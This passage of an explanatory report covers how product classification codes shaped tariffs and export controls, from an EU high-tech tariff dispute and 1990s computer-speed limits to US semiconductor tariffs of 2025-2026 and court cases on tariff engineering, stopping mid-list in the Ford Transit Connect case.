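According to Lexgo's legal news report *European Union to reduce high tech product tariffs*, the EU taxed set-top boxes that had certain types of modem or a device for recording or reproduction. The EU interpreted "modem" in a narrow, technical way that excluded boxes connecting to the internet by newer means, such as Ethernet. The panel rejected that limit and held that a hard disk for recording television did not automatically take a box outside the description.

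The printers were a harder case because the promise covering them was written as a product code, and the panel had to work out what the code had covered in the 1990s. Office copiers then reflected light from the page onto a drum, while a multifunction printer scans the page and prints the file. The EU treated the two processes as the same, and a statement from its customs committee classified any machine that could copy 12 or more pages a minute as a copier. The panel held that scanning and printing was not photocopying in the sense of the old copier code, so the EU could not use that code to exclude these printers from computer equipment.

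On this reasoning, a tariff concession still covers a product that gains functions, as long as the original words describe it. New functions don't automatically end or extend the concession. The panel found that the EU was taxing at least some products it had promised to exempt, which is narrower than a general right to duty-free treatment for anything that contains a computer screen. The Office of the US Trade Representative presented the result more broadly in *United States Wins WTO Dispute with EU on High-Tech Products* (2010), but it was describing a case it had won.

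The EU did not appeal. The WTO adopted the report on September 21, 2010, and the EU confirmed on October 15 that it would comply, according to the European Commission. By then some of the disputed classification rules were about five years old, and monitors had changed again.

### Counting a computer's speed

Export officials in the 1990s had a measure that did not depend on what a computer was for. They limited computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For a simple processor the calculation was roughly:

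CTP = peak operations per second, in millions × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)

The formula weighted each operation by its word length, or bit length, so a 64-bit operation had a weight of 1 and a 32-bit operation a weight of 2/3. For a machine with several processors, it added their results, discounting every processor after the first.

In the early 1990s the United States set the threshold for a supercomputer at 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 it raised the threshold to 1,500. From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier, about 50 countries including China, India and Russia, had separate limits for civilian and military buyers, and exporters needed a licence to ship any computer that exceeded them.

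| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

That is five increases in 30 months. The civilian limit rose 27-fold in just over six years and the military limit 95-fold. Officials raised the limits because ordinary computers got faster and they did not want to process a licence for every office server. Weapons designers did not need 95 times as much computing power in 2002 as in 1995.

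A speed limit of this kind works only if some military task needs a faster machine than the limit allows and such machines are hard to buy elsewhere. Officials could raise the limit to keep it above the speed of machines sold in shops, but each increase also allowed the export of machines fast enough for some of the military tasks the limit was meant to cover. Keeping the limit unchanged would not have kept those machines from foreign buyers if they could get them from a dealer in a third country.

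In 1997, after reports that American computers had reached Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories, Congress passed a law that required exporters to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. The law also slowed changes to that threshold by making the president wait 180 days before a higher one took effect. For a while, the wait was about as long as a processor stayed at the top of the market. Congress cut it to 60 days in 2000.

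### The Power Mac G4

Apple announced the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for designers and other professionals, on August 31, 1999. Its processor had a new unit that could apply one instruction to four 32-bit numbers at once, and could multiply and add in the same step. That makes 8 operations per cycle, or 4,000 million a second at 500 MHz. Multiplying by 2/3 gives about 2,700 MTOPS. Even a 400 MHz version would reach about 2,100.

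The Mac was therefore slightly above the 2,000 line. The White House had announced a higher line two months earlier, but the 180-day waiting period had not ended. Apple could sell the computer freely in most of the world, but it had to notify the government before shipping one to a third-tier country, and it needed a licence to sell to a military buyer there.

Apple made a television advertisement about this, in which tanks surrounded the computer and the narrator said the government had classified it as a weapon. That was an exaggeration, because the Commerce Department controlled the Mac as a civilian product with possible military uses, and civilian customers in China could still buy one after the notice period. The Mac was well below the new threshold when it took effect in early 2000.

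Nobody had designed the limit with desktop publishing in mind, so this is a clear case of over-inclusion. The error lasted only about five months because it came from a number that was already due to change, whereas no change was scheduled for the classification of LAN equipment.

### Clusters and the 2006 formula

A worse problem was that buyers could get around the limits. In 1994 researchers at NASA built a parallel computer called Beowulf by connecting 16 ordinary processors over an ordinary office network. Others copied the design with hundreds of machines. A buyer who couldn't get a licence for one fast computer could order many slow ones, each far below the limit, and connect them after delivery.

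A cluster is not a full substitute for a supercomputer, because its machines exchange data over a network that is much slower than the links inside a single computer. The slower network hardly affects work that splits into independent pieces, such as trying many passwords or running the same simulation with different starting values, but it greatly slows a single large simulation in which every part depends on its neighbours at every step. Clusters were still good enough for many of the tasks that worried officials. Partly for this reason, the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, concluded in December 2000 that controlling individual machines had become ineffective.

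The United States and its partners replaced the measure in the 2006 rule change described earlier. The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only floating-point operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. It multiplies each processor's peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors, which handle long rows of numbers together and were typical of specialised supercomputers, and by 0.3 for all others. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, so a vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second before weighting, and an ordinary machine at 2.5 trillion.

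The weights let officials keep controlling specialised supercomputers without also controlling office servers. They did not solve the cluster problem, because under the formula exporters add up processors that share memory but not machines connected by a local network.

An illustrative server of the period has a peak of 48 billion 64-bit operations a second, which gives it an APP of 0.3 × 0.048, or 0.0144. A thousand of them on a network have a combined peak of 48 trillion operations a second, about 19 times what an ordinary machine needed to cross the limit. Each server still has an APP of 0.0144, so the exporter can ship them all without reaching the limit.

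The new measure also did not count calculations on numbers shorter than 64 bits, because the calculations of most concern at the time needed 64-bit precision. The fast unit in the Power Mac handled only 32-bit numbers, so it would have added nothing to the computer's APP. AI calculations mostly use 16-bit or shorter numbers, so the later limits on AI chips needed a formula that counts them.

### The PlayStation 2, in Tokyo and in Washington

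Sony's PlayStation 2 went on sale in Japan in March 2000 for 39,800 yen. In April Japan's trade ministry placed the console and its memory card under export control, as general-purpose products with possible uses in conventional weapons. Anyone taking more than 50,000 yen worth out of the country needed permission, so a traveler could carry only one console without it. Press reports at the time said the ministry was concerned that the graphics hardware could help guide a missile. Sony still launched the console in the United States that October.

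Two years later, U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Sony PlayStation 2; ADP machines; Retail Set; Accessories* (ruling HQ 964682, July 15, 2002) classified the same machine as a video game, not a computer. The agency recorded performance figures much like those in an export official's file, including about 6 billion floating-point operations a second and 150 million three-dimensional vectors a second. Export control lists of the period also limited the vector rate. None of these figures affected the classification.

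Instead, the result depended on an optional kit with Sony's own version of the Linux operating system. Sony demonstrated the console running the kit to the agency on August 23, 2001. With the kit installed, the console could meet all four conditions for a computer, and users could write and run their own programs. But the kit did not count because Sony did not pack it with the console. Without it, the agency found no proof that users could program the console freely or make it do arithmetic of their choice.

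Customs then had to choose among headings for games, video players and sound players, because the console also played DVDs and music CDs. It treated those functions as secondary to the games and chose heading 9504 as the most specific. The console kept its old category despite the two added functions, much as the European monitors did in 2010.

In Europe, though, Sony had reason to want the console classified as a computer. In a British appeal over the same console, the High Court judge, Lawrence Collins, noted that until the end of 2003 the European duty was zero for a computer and 1.7 percent for a video game. Sony was trying to recover the difference. A company could therefore ask customs officials to treat its console as a computer while asking export control officials to treat it as a toy.

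The two governments' positions were compatible because they answered different questions. The Japanese ministry considered what the hardware could do for a determined buyer, and a lock on the disc drive is a modest obstacle to someone building a weapon. American customs considered what an ordinary buyer would get in the box. In 2003, researchers at the University of Illinois used Sony's Linux kit to connect about 70 PlayStation 2 consoles, each classified under the tariff as a video game, into a small supercomputer.

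By the time customs ruled, the console was far below the American limit on computing speed. Its six billion 32-bit operations a second come to about 4,000 MTOPS, which was above the military limit when the Power Mac went on sale, but in July 2002 the limit was 190,000.

### How the Harmonized System catches up

Unlike the speed limits, the HS has a regular procedure for new products. It has produced editions in 1996, 2002, 2007, 2012, 2017 and 2022, and the next one applies from January 1, 2028. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) describes the steps. The HS Committee prepares amendments, and the governing council of the World Customs Organization (WCO) recommends them to the treaty's members. If no member objects within six months, the amendments count as accepted, and every member then has to bring its tariff into line.

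The latest review ran from July 2019 to June 2025, a year longer than normal, because the COVID-19 pandemic delayed discussions, according to the World Customs Organization's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028*. The committee finished its draft in March 2025, the council adopted it on June 28, and the WCO announced its acceptance on January 21, 2026. Members then had almost two years to change their laws and computer systems. In the United States, the International Trade Commission, which maintains the tariff, opened an investigation on August 15, 2025 to prepare its recommendations to the president, according to its *Recommended Modifications in the Harmonized Tariff Schedule* (2026).

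A product that appeared when the review began in 2019 will therefore have waited eight and a half years for a code, provided the committee noticed it. Drones waited at least as long for heading 8806. A product that missed the March 2025 draft would have to wait for the next edition, which would come in 2033 on the normal five-year schedule.

In the meantime the committee can decide individual cases and revise the Explanatory Notes. It made 66 classification decisions at its spring 2025 session, according to *HS 2028*, from the customs software company AEB. These decisions can only place a new product in an existing category.

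The 2028 edition contains 299 sets of amendments. They add six headings and 428 subheadings and delete five headings and 172 subheadings. The new total is 1,229 headings and 5,852 subheadings. The WCO's account gives most space to vaccines, emergency medical supplies, dietary supplements and plastic waste.

AI accelerators and AI servers get no heading of their own in the WCO's 2028 amendment. Thomson Reuters' *WCO 2028 amendment* (2026) lists all six new headings, and none is in chapter 84 or 85. Two cover seafood, two cover vaccines, one covers dietary supplements, and one covers unfinished hat shapes.

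The amendments make changes lower down in the technology chapters. The European Commission lists semiconductors, transducers (devices such as sensors that convert one kind of signal into another), cleaning robots and drones among the affected products. USITC's *New Section 1205 Webpage* adds manufacturing equipment and electric devices. None of these summaries mentions an accelerator, a GPU or an AI server. They cover 299 sets of amendments in a few paragraphs, so they could have left out a new six-digit line within heading 8471 or 8473, but it would be surprising if all of them had.

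Without a new international code, AI racks will probably stay in subheading 8471.50 with ordinary servers, where U.S. Customs and Border Protection put the GB300 NVL72. A country that wants to count AI servers sooner could add a national code, as China did for robots, but nobody could compare its figures with another country's.

The new edition also affects rules that cite the old codes. A law that identifies human vaccines by heading 3002 will have the wrong heading from January 1, 2028, when those vaccines move to 3007. The WCO is preparing tables that match old codes to new ones. Where an old code splits in two, a table can only list both successors, and the officials responsible for each tariff, quota or exemption have to decide which the rule was meant to cover.

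## What went wrong when tariffs and exemptions were tied to these codes?

In April 2025 the United States exempted semiconductors from its new "reciprocal" tariffs but still taxed many of the AI chips entering the country. The exemption listed tariff codes for chips, while AI accelerators mostly arrive on boards or in servers, which have other codes. Nine days later the White House corrected the list by treating laptops, smartphones and monitors as semiconductors too. In January 2026 it attached a chip tariff to three computer codes, none of which covers a chip imported on its own.

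### The April 2025 exemption

Executive Order 14257 of April 2, 2025 put an extra duty on nearly all imports. The rate was 10 percent from April 5, with higher rates for dozens of countries from April 9, including 32 percent for Taiwan. The order exempted "semiconductors", and an annex listed the product codes that the word covered.

The White House annex lists 16 codes for chips. Eleven are in heading 8541, which covers diodes, transistors and similar devices, and the other five make up all of heading 8542, which covers integrated circuits. The drafters chose with some care, leaving out LEDs, solar cells and solar panels, which are also in heading 8541. But they included nothing from headings 8471 or 8473, so the list has no computers or computer parts. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reported that the two codes for graphics cards were missing.

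Suppose a GPU made in Taiwan is worth $25,000 as a loose chip and $30,000 on a board, and a server containing eight of them is worth $300,000. At 10 percent, an importer owed nothing on the loose chip, $3,000 on the board and $30,000 on the server. Taiwan's 32 percent rate would have raised the duty on the server to $96,000, but that rate lasted only a day. On April 9, President Trump ordered a cut to 10 percent for every country except China, whose rate he raised to 125 percent, effective April 10.

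Importers could avoid some or all of the reciprocal tariff on servers for reasons unrelated to chips. The order exempted Mexican goods, including any server that customs counted as Mexican. Another rule exempted American content, but only if it made up at least 20 percent of a product's value. An importer paid duty on $8,000 of a $10,000 server if it contained $2,000 of American-made components, but on the full $10,000 if it contained $1,900.

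The gap could have been deliberate, since a government that wants companies to assemble servers at home might well exempt chips and tax finished servers. But the exemption list also omitted heading 8486, which covers the machines that make chips, and it is hard to see why anyone would have wanted to raise the cost of building American chip factories. A 10 percent tariff on a $200 million lithography machine is $20 million.

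### The correction

On April 11 President Trump signed a memorandum, the White House's *Clarification of Exceptions Under Executive Order 14257* (2025), which gives 20 codes as the meaning of "semiconductors". Twelve of them repeat the original list, with the five codes of heading 8542 merged into one. The other eight were new:

- 8471, computers
- 8473.30, computer parts
- 8486, machines for making chips
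- 8517.13, smartphones
- 8517.62, network equipment
- 8523.51, solid-state storage
- 8524, flat-panel display modules
- 8528.52, computer monitors

The memorandum backdated the change to April 5 and ordered refunds. According to Thompson Coburn (2025), customs told importers in a notice to correct their entries as soon as possible, within 10 days of the cargo's release.

The new list fixed the accelerator problem, but it also exempted many other products. Heading 8471 includes keyboards and mice. Subheading 8473.30 includes the SambaNova chassis, which arrived without its processors, so an AI machine missing its main chips counted as a semiconductor. The Pandaminer, which had eight working GPUs, was still not exempt because customs had classified it under heading 8543.

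The memorandum presents the whole list as what the word had meant from the start. That is hard to believe of smartphones, which faced a 125 percent tariff and were probably the most urgent item. The president still treated the matter as open. That Sunday he wrote that "NOBODY is getting 'off the hook'" and promised to look at semiconductors and the whole electronics supply chain, according to The Irish Times' *‘The threat of the US kneecapping itself is real’* (2025). The April exemption had failed because most chips enter the country inside other products, and analysts told the newspaper that a chip tariff would be difficult for the same reason.

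The reciprocal tariffs lasted less than a year. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that the emergency powers law behind them does not authorise tariffs, because the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*. Without the tariffs, the exemption had no purpose. A replacement tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows temporary duties for up to 150 days, ran from February 24 to July 24, 2026, according to a White House annex.

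### Chinese chips inside other goods

The Section 301 duties on Chinese semiconductors, which doubled from 25 to 50 percent on January 1, 2025, have the same gap. They apply to codes in chapter 28 (which includes the purified silicon used for wafers), chapter 38 (the wafers) and chapter 85 (the chips). A chip imported on a computer board is outside these codes because the board is classified in chapter 84.

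The tariff on a $5 Chinese microcontroller, a simple control chip, depends on how it is imported. If the chip is imported by itself, the importer owes $2.50. If it is on a Chinese computer board, it is part of a product under 8473.30, which has its own Section 301 rate. That rate was 25 percent when customs ruled on SambaNova in 2022, so the chip's share would be $1.25. If the chip is inside a washing machine made in Thailand, the importer owes nothing on it under Section 301, because the machine isn't Chinese.

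In December 2024, the Office of the US Trade Representative opened a further investigation into China's older types of chip and said it would look at chips built into products such as cars and medical devices. A year later it found China's practices actionable and announced a duty, initially zero and due to rise in June 2027. The duty applied to a list of chip codes, so it left out chips inside other goods.

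Taxing the chips inside a washing machine is difficult in practice because customs would need to know which chips the machine contains, who made them, where, and what they cost. Many importers of washing machines couldn't provide that information.

### What the January 2026 tariff covers

Proclamation 11002, which President Trump signed on January 14, 2026, is based on a finding that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only around 10 percent of those it needs. Its first phase combines trade negotiations with an immediate 25 percent duty on what the White House calls "a very narrow category of semiconductors". The second phase would bring broader tariffs.

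A product in that category must fall under 8471.50, 8471.80 or 8473.30, and it must be or contain a logic chip within one of two performance bands. But a chip imported alone belongs in heading 8542, which is not one of them. Read literally, the tariff covers an accelerator only once it is mounted on something.

| Measure | Loose chip (8542) | Board (8473.30) | Server (8471.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
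| Reciprocal tariff, April 5, 2025 | Exempt | Taxed | Taxed |
| The same, after the correction | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| Section 301 semiconductor duty on China | 50% | Not covered | Not covered |
| Proclamation 11002 | Not covered | 25% if within a band | 25% if within a band |

The duty applies to the value of the whole article. If a server worth $300,000 contains eight H200 modules worth $240,000 in total, the importer owes $75,000. Of that, $15,000 is for the central processors, memory, fans and metal around the modules.

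The drafters were more careful with the clauses on how the tariff interacts with other trade rules. The 25 percent tariff applies even to goods that qualify under a free trade agreement, so a rack cannot avoid it by gaining North American status from the old USMCA list. Clause 5 prevents the emergency tariffs and other Section 232 duties from applying on top of it.

That clause has a side effect, though, because it covers only goods on which the chip tariff is paid. As customs described the system in January 2026, a server was excused from the aluminium duty only if the 25 percent chip tariff had been paid on it.

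Importers must also declare a new code for goods in the three subheadings that don't meet the technical limits, including ordinary office servers and empty chassis. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* assigns these goods 9903.79.02, which carries zero duty.

### Six accelerators and two bands

The first band requires a total processing performance (TPP) above 14,000 and below 17,500, and memory bandwidth above 4,500 and below 5,000 gigabytes per second. The second requires a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second. The figures below come from the manufacturers' data sheets, with Nvidia's converted to dense rates. Each TPP is the 8-bit rate multiplied by 8.

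| Accelerator | Dense 8-bit rate (trillions per second) | TPP | Bandwidth (GB/s) | 25% duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (SXM module) | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 | No, memory too slow |
| Nvidia H200 (SXM module) | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes, first band |
| Nvidia H200 NVL (card) | 1,670.5 | 13,364 | 4,800 | No, TPP too low |
| AMD MI300X | 2,610 | 20,880 | 5,300 | No, memory too slow |
| AMD MI325X | 2,610 | 20,880 | 6,000 | Yes, second band |
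| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No, too fast |

The H100 and H200 modules have the same computing speed, and so do the two AMD chips. The tariff applies to only one chip in each pair, solely because their memory differs. It doesn't apply to the Blackwell chip, the most capable of the six, because that chip exceeds both bands.

The tariff also treats the two versions of the H200 differently. Nvidia sells the chip as a module for large servers and as a somewhat slower card, the H200 NVL, for standard servers. The card's TPP is about 5 percent below the first band, so the tariff doesn't apply to it. The card had been on sale for more than a year when the tariff began, so it wasn't a response to the rule.

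The second band is so narrow that rounding matters. The proclamation tells importers to use the highest rate that the manufacturer claims in its brochure or similar material. AMD gives the MI325X's rate as 2.61 quadrillion operations per second, which works out to a TPP of 20,880. If AMD had rounded the rate to 2.6, the TPP would be exactly 20,800 and the chip would fall outside the band, which covers only chips above that number.

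These limits make little sense given the finding about dependence on imports, because a country worried about foreign chips should worry at least as much about the B200 as about the H200. The bands were instead drawn to fit particular products. The White House fact sheet named the H200 and the MI325X, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*.

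The tariff was more likely meant to raise money from chips bound for China. In December 2025 President Trump said that the government would take 25 percent of H200 sales there. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but a duty on chips that enter the United States before leaving again can raise the same money. An export rule issued in the same week as the tariff requires such chips to be tested in the United States before they go to China.

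Clause 6 fits this explanation because it denies importers drawback, the refund they can normally claim on duty paid for goods they re-export. For that purpose, the two bands are about the right size, and it would be unfair to call the omission of the Blackwell chip an oversight.

### The exemptions

Seven exemptions remove the duty for uses within the United States: large data centres, repairs and replacements, research and development, startups, consumer products, civil industry and the public sector. The Commerce Secretary can add others. Each of the seven has its own code for the importer to declare.

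The tariff exemption for a "U.S. data center" covers facilities that need more than 100 megawatts of new load dedicated to AI work. If each accelerator draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 100 megawatts would power about 67,000 accelerators. A 20-megawatt facility would hold about 13,000. At $30,000 per accelerator, its owner would owe about $100 million in duty, while the owner of a facility with 120 megawatts of new AI load would owe nothing. Most companies' own data centers are far below 100 megawatts.

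The word "new" also causes problems. An operator that replaces old servers in a 300-megawatt facility without using more power adds no new load. The exemption for replacements may cover it, but the proclamation does not define "replacements", and swapping an old accelerator for one several times as fast is arguably an upgrade. A 150-megawatt site that devotes only 60 megawatts to AI also seems not to qualify.

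The definition of "startup" comes from the "emerging growth company" category in securities law, which Congress created in 2012 to relieve smaller companies of some disclosure duties when they sell shares to the public. A company qualifies if its annual revenue is below a limit that regulators set at $1.235 billion in 2022, and it normally loses the status about five years after its first public share sale. Its age doesn't otherwise matter, so a private logistics company founded in 1970 with revenue of $900 million could qualify, but a three-year-old AI company with revenue of $1.5 billion could not.

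A company also loses the status if it issues more than $1 billion of non-convertible debt securities, such as ordinary bonds, within three years. Companies that rent out AI computing often sell bonds to buy accelerators, so a fast-growing one could lose the exemption by raising money for the chips it wants to import.

The research exemption is much wider. It covers any systematic application of knowledge toward producing useful "materials, devices, services or methods", so most companies that train AI models could probably claim it. The consumer exemption currently has almost no effect because it covers gaming and personal computing, and H200 and MI325X modules aren't used in gaming PCs.

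| Use of imported H200 modules | Exemption | 25% duty? |
|---|---|---|
| New 150-megawatt AI site | Data centre | No |
| University lab, 2 megawatts | Research | No |
| Private logistics company, revenue $900 million | Startup | No |
| Large bank running customer chatbots, 20 megawatts | None that clearly fits | Yes |
| Testing in the United States, then shipment to China | None | Yes, with no refund |

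The bank uses the chips in America and threatens national security no more than the logistics company does, but it would pay the same duty that applies to a shipment bound for China.

The exemptions depend on how a chip is used after import. A distributor that imports 1,000 modules for stock may not know whether a university or a bank will buy them. The proclamation lets the Commerce Secretary decide whether importers must certify the end use, and the January customs guidance lists the codes but doesn't specify any proof of end use.

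### Who paid

Very few importers seem to have paid the duty. In *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, published by the Taiwanese trade publication Digitimes, Hsiao (2026) reported that importers paid little or no duty on $143.2 billion of computer processing units that entered the United States in the first half of 2026. At 25 percent, the duty on the whole amount would have been $35.8 billion.

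Hsiao credits the data centre exemption, which surely helped, but the bands probably did more. The figure covers all processing units, including ordinary Dell servers with no accelerator and racks such as the GB300 NVL72, whose chips are too fast for either band. Those goods didn't need an exemption, but ordinary trade statistics can't separate them from H200 servers, which share their code.

Customs could measure how much each part of the rule let through by totalling the imports declared under two codes. Importers declare 9903.79.02 for goods that fall outside the bands and 9903.79.03 when they rely on the data centre exemption.

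This distinction affects estimates of what would happen if the exemption ended. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) cites a June analysis by the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies. The analysis estimated that applying the 25 percent rate to data centres would cost $90 billion a year, eliminate 243,000 jobs, and cause about $450 billion of planned capacity to be cancelled, delayed or built elsewhere. Losses that large would require a tariff on the chips that data centres mostly buy, but if the government ended the exemption and kept the two bands, a buyer of Blackwell racks would still owe nothing.

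### The second phase

The proclamation required the Commerce Secretary to update the president by July 1, 2026 on the market for chips used in American data centres, so that he could decide whether to change the tariff. Stan reported on August 27 that the update had not been published. The proclamation doesn't require publication, so the president may have received it on time. Companies planning data centres still had to guess whether the exemption would last.

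On the same day, Tom's Hardware summarised a POLITICO report, based on eight unnamed sources, that the administration was considering duties on products built with chips, including laptops, games consoles and data centre servers. Commerce officials had indicated privately that the January exemptions might not carry over. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured letting each company import some chips duty-free, with the amount tied to the production it had promised in the United States. The talks also covered a phase-in period, and the plan could still change substantially.

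Lutnick has also publicly said that a broad tariff is coming and that companies committing to American manufacturing would be exempt, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

Extending the tariff to finished products would close the gap that let chips mounted on boards avoid it in 2025, but would create new problems. Laptops are in heading 8471 and game consoles are in heading 9504, so a list limited to computer codes would miss the consoles.

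The drafters would also have to choose whether to tax a product's full value or only the value of its chips. For a $1,000 laptop with $200 of chips, a 25 percent duty comes to $250 on the full value and $50 on the chips alone. A duty on the full value is easy to collect but mostly taxes the screen, battery and case. A duty on the chips matches the purpose better, but the importer has to know the value of every chip inside.

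Under Lutnick's quota, officials would also have to decide whose allowance a laptop uses up. One laptop may contain an Intel processor, Samsung memory and a Taiwanese network chip, and a fourth company may import it. Tariff codes don't identify any of these companies, so the government would need a separate system to track which chips go into finished goods.

*Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, argues that chip tariffs would make computing and communications equipment more expensive, so businesses would invest less in it and the economy would grow more slowly. A duty that covered servers would probably have a much stronger effect than the January tariff, which hardly any data centre pays.

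The existence of the chip tariff is also shaping a second set of duties. On November 25, 2026, the US Trade Representative found that excess manufacturing capacity in 14 economies burdens American commerce and proposed new Section 301 duties (USTR (2026)). The proposal caps the rate at 15 percent for South Korea, Japan, Taiwan, the European Union and Switzerland, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). China's rate could reach 40 percent if its trade truce with the United States collapses. No duty would take effect before a public hearing on January 25, 2027.

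This time the drafters listed IT devices as a separate exclusion from the start, whatever their use, instead of stretching the word "semiconductors" to cover them. They also excluded semiconductors, because they considered them already covered by Section 232. But the Section 232 duty applies only to boards and computers with a logic chip in one of two narrow bands, so a Korean memory chip imported on its own would therefore face neither duty. Washington had named chips among its main examples of South Korean overproduction, as 안 (2026) notes in South Korea's *Electronic Times*.

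## How do importers respond to a line between two categories?

A company that wanted to avoid the January 2026 chip tariff could design an accelerator to fall just below the tariff's first band, as Nvidia's H200 NVL card already does. American customs law lets a manufacturer change a product to get a lower duty, but it doesn't let an importer disguise one product as another or misdescribe it on the customs papers. Judges have disagreed since the 1880s about what separates a real change from a disguise. Misdescription is easier to define but harder to detect, and much of what economists know about it comes from comparing two countries' records of the same trade.

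### Making a different product

In the 1870s the United States taxed imported sugar by its colour. Customs officers compared each sample with the Dutch standard, a set of numbered glass bottles holding sugar that ranged from dark to nearly white. The duty was 1.75 cents a pound for sugar no lighter than No. 7 and rose in steps to 3.25 cents for the lightest grades. An 1875 law raised every rate by 25 percent.

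Colour was a fair guide to quality when refiners boiled cane juice in open pans. With vacuum pans and centrifuges, they could make sugar that was dark but almost pure. In 1879 the Treasury told its officers to test sugar with a polariscope, an instrument that measures sugar content, and to charge a higher rate on purer sugar even if it was dark. On 100,000 pounds of the darkest grade, the duty could rise from about $2,190 to about $2,810.

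The importers S. & W. Welsh sued to recover the extra duty. The customs collector offered to prove that the manufacturer had darkened the sugar by adding molasses or extra lime during boiling. In *Merritt v. Welsh* (1881), the U.S. Supreme Court majority thought this made no difference, asking, "Has not a manufacturer a right to make his goods as he pleases?" It reasoned that Congress had chosen a colour test and could change it if it no longer worked.

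The majority left open whether a manufacturer who coloured the sugar after finishing it would be committing fraud. Justice Matthews, who dissented with Justice Harlan, saw no difference between that and colouring it during manufacture. That is a good objection, since the buyer gets the same pure sugar and the Treasury loses the same money either way. The majority was more worried about giving customs officers wide discretion to decide why a refiner had used so much molasses.

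In *United States v. Citroen* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same idea to pearls. The duty was 60 percent on "pearls set or strung" and 10 percent on loose ones. Bernard Citroen imported 37 loose pearls in 1906. His brother had sometimes strung them on a silk cord while offering them for sale in Europe, and the buyer, a Mrs. Leeds, had worn them as a necklace. She bought them for delivery in the United States, then added six more pearls to make her necklace.

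Customs charged 60 percent on pearls that had been strung before but arrived loose. The Court allowed only 10 percent, because officers must judge goods in the condition in which they arrive, and the statute covered strung pearls, not pearls that had once been strung or would be strung again. Removing the cord from $100,000 of pearls would therefore save an importer $50,000 in duty. The Court also said that nobody may escape a duty "by resort to disguise or artifice", and cited an earlier case in which an importer had hidden good tobacco inside bales of poor tobacco.

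In *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* (2017), the U.S. Court of International Trade compared two old shotgun cases that show how the rule works for goods that arrive in pieces. In the first, one importer brought in gunstocks and arranged for another to bring in the barrels. The Supreme Court held in 1892 that the stocks should be classified as gunstocks, even though the importers planned to assemble complete guns. In the second, stocks and barrels arrived on the same ship for the same importer, and an appeals court classified them as guns.

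The same reasoning probably applies to AI servers. Customs classified SambaNova's chassis as a part because it arrived without its processors. If a company sent a chassis and its processors in separate boxes on the same plane, customs would have good grounds to treat the shipment as a complete machine.

### Disguising the same product

In the 1960s Europe raised its duty on American chicken, and the United States retaliated with a 25 percent duty on trucks. The truck duty was still in force in 2009, when Ford began importing the Transit Connect, a small van that it built in Turkey. The duty on passenger vehicles was 2.5 percent. On a $20,000 van, for example, the duty would be $500 if the van was classified as a passenger vehicle and $5,000 if it was classified as a cargo van.

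Customers ordered the disputed vans as two-seat cargo vans, but Ford imported them with a second row of seats and declared them as passenger vehicles. After the vans cleared customs but before they left the port, a contractor removed the second-row seats and seat belts, bolted a steel panel over the footwell and laid a cargo mat. On some vans it also replaced the side windows with solid panels. Ford recycled or scrapped the seats.

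Over time Ford made the seats cheaper. The final version had no headrests, fewer of the wires that support a passenger's back, and cheaper fabric than the front seats had. Removing the seat took less than a minute.

Import specialists in Baltimore noticed the practice while reviewing one of Ford's entries, according to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *HQ H220856* (2013). Customs opened an investigation in February 2012, almost three years after the imports began, and ruled on January 30, 2013 that the vans were cargo vehicles.

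Ford sued, and the U.S. Court of International Trade ruled in its favor on August 9, 2017. Judge Mark Barnett reasoned that the vans had real seats that met federal safety standards when they arrived, so Ford's plan to remove them was irrelevant, as Mrs. Leeds's plan for her pearls had been. He also thought that a disguise has to hide what a product is, and Ford had concealed nothing in the vans. It had made a cheap seat to get a lower duty, which he considered legitimate tariff engineering, the usual name for designing goods with the tariff in mind.

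Customs officials defined disguise differently, by whether anyone buys the product in the form in which it arrives. In 1986 they had classified a pair of overalls as shorts because buyers would cut off and throw away the bib. Heartland By-Products later imported sugar syrup with added molasses, which kept the syrup outside a sugar quota, and removed the molasses after import. An appeals court ruled against Heartland in 2001 on the meaning of a tariff term. One judge, Daniel Friedman, went further and called the molasses a disguise, because adding and removing it had no manufacturing or commercial purpose.

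Judge Barnett declined to follow Friedman, fearing that customs officers would have to decide which steps in a factory were genuine and that importers could no longer predict their duties. But Ford never sold the van with its back seats, so it is hard to describe that version as a real product, and Friedman's reasoning fits it well.

The Federal Circuit's *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019) reversed Barnett's decision on June 7, 2019. The judges didn't decide whether the seats were a disguise. They relied on the wording of heading 8703, which covers vehicles "principally designed for the transport of persons". A court can't apply those words, they reasoned, without considering what the designers intended. Under the test that they applied, a vehicle belongs in the heading only if its intended purpose of carrying people outweighs its intended purpose of carrying goods. A court has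 to weigh three kinds of evidence:

- The vehicle's structure, such as its chassis, engine and doors, which favoured Ford because the van shared much of it with the passenger version and the Ford Focus.
- Its fittings, which counted against Ford. The rear had no air vents, speakers or side airbags, and much of the floor was bare metal.
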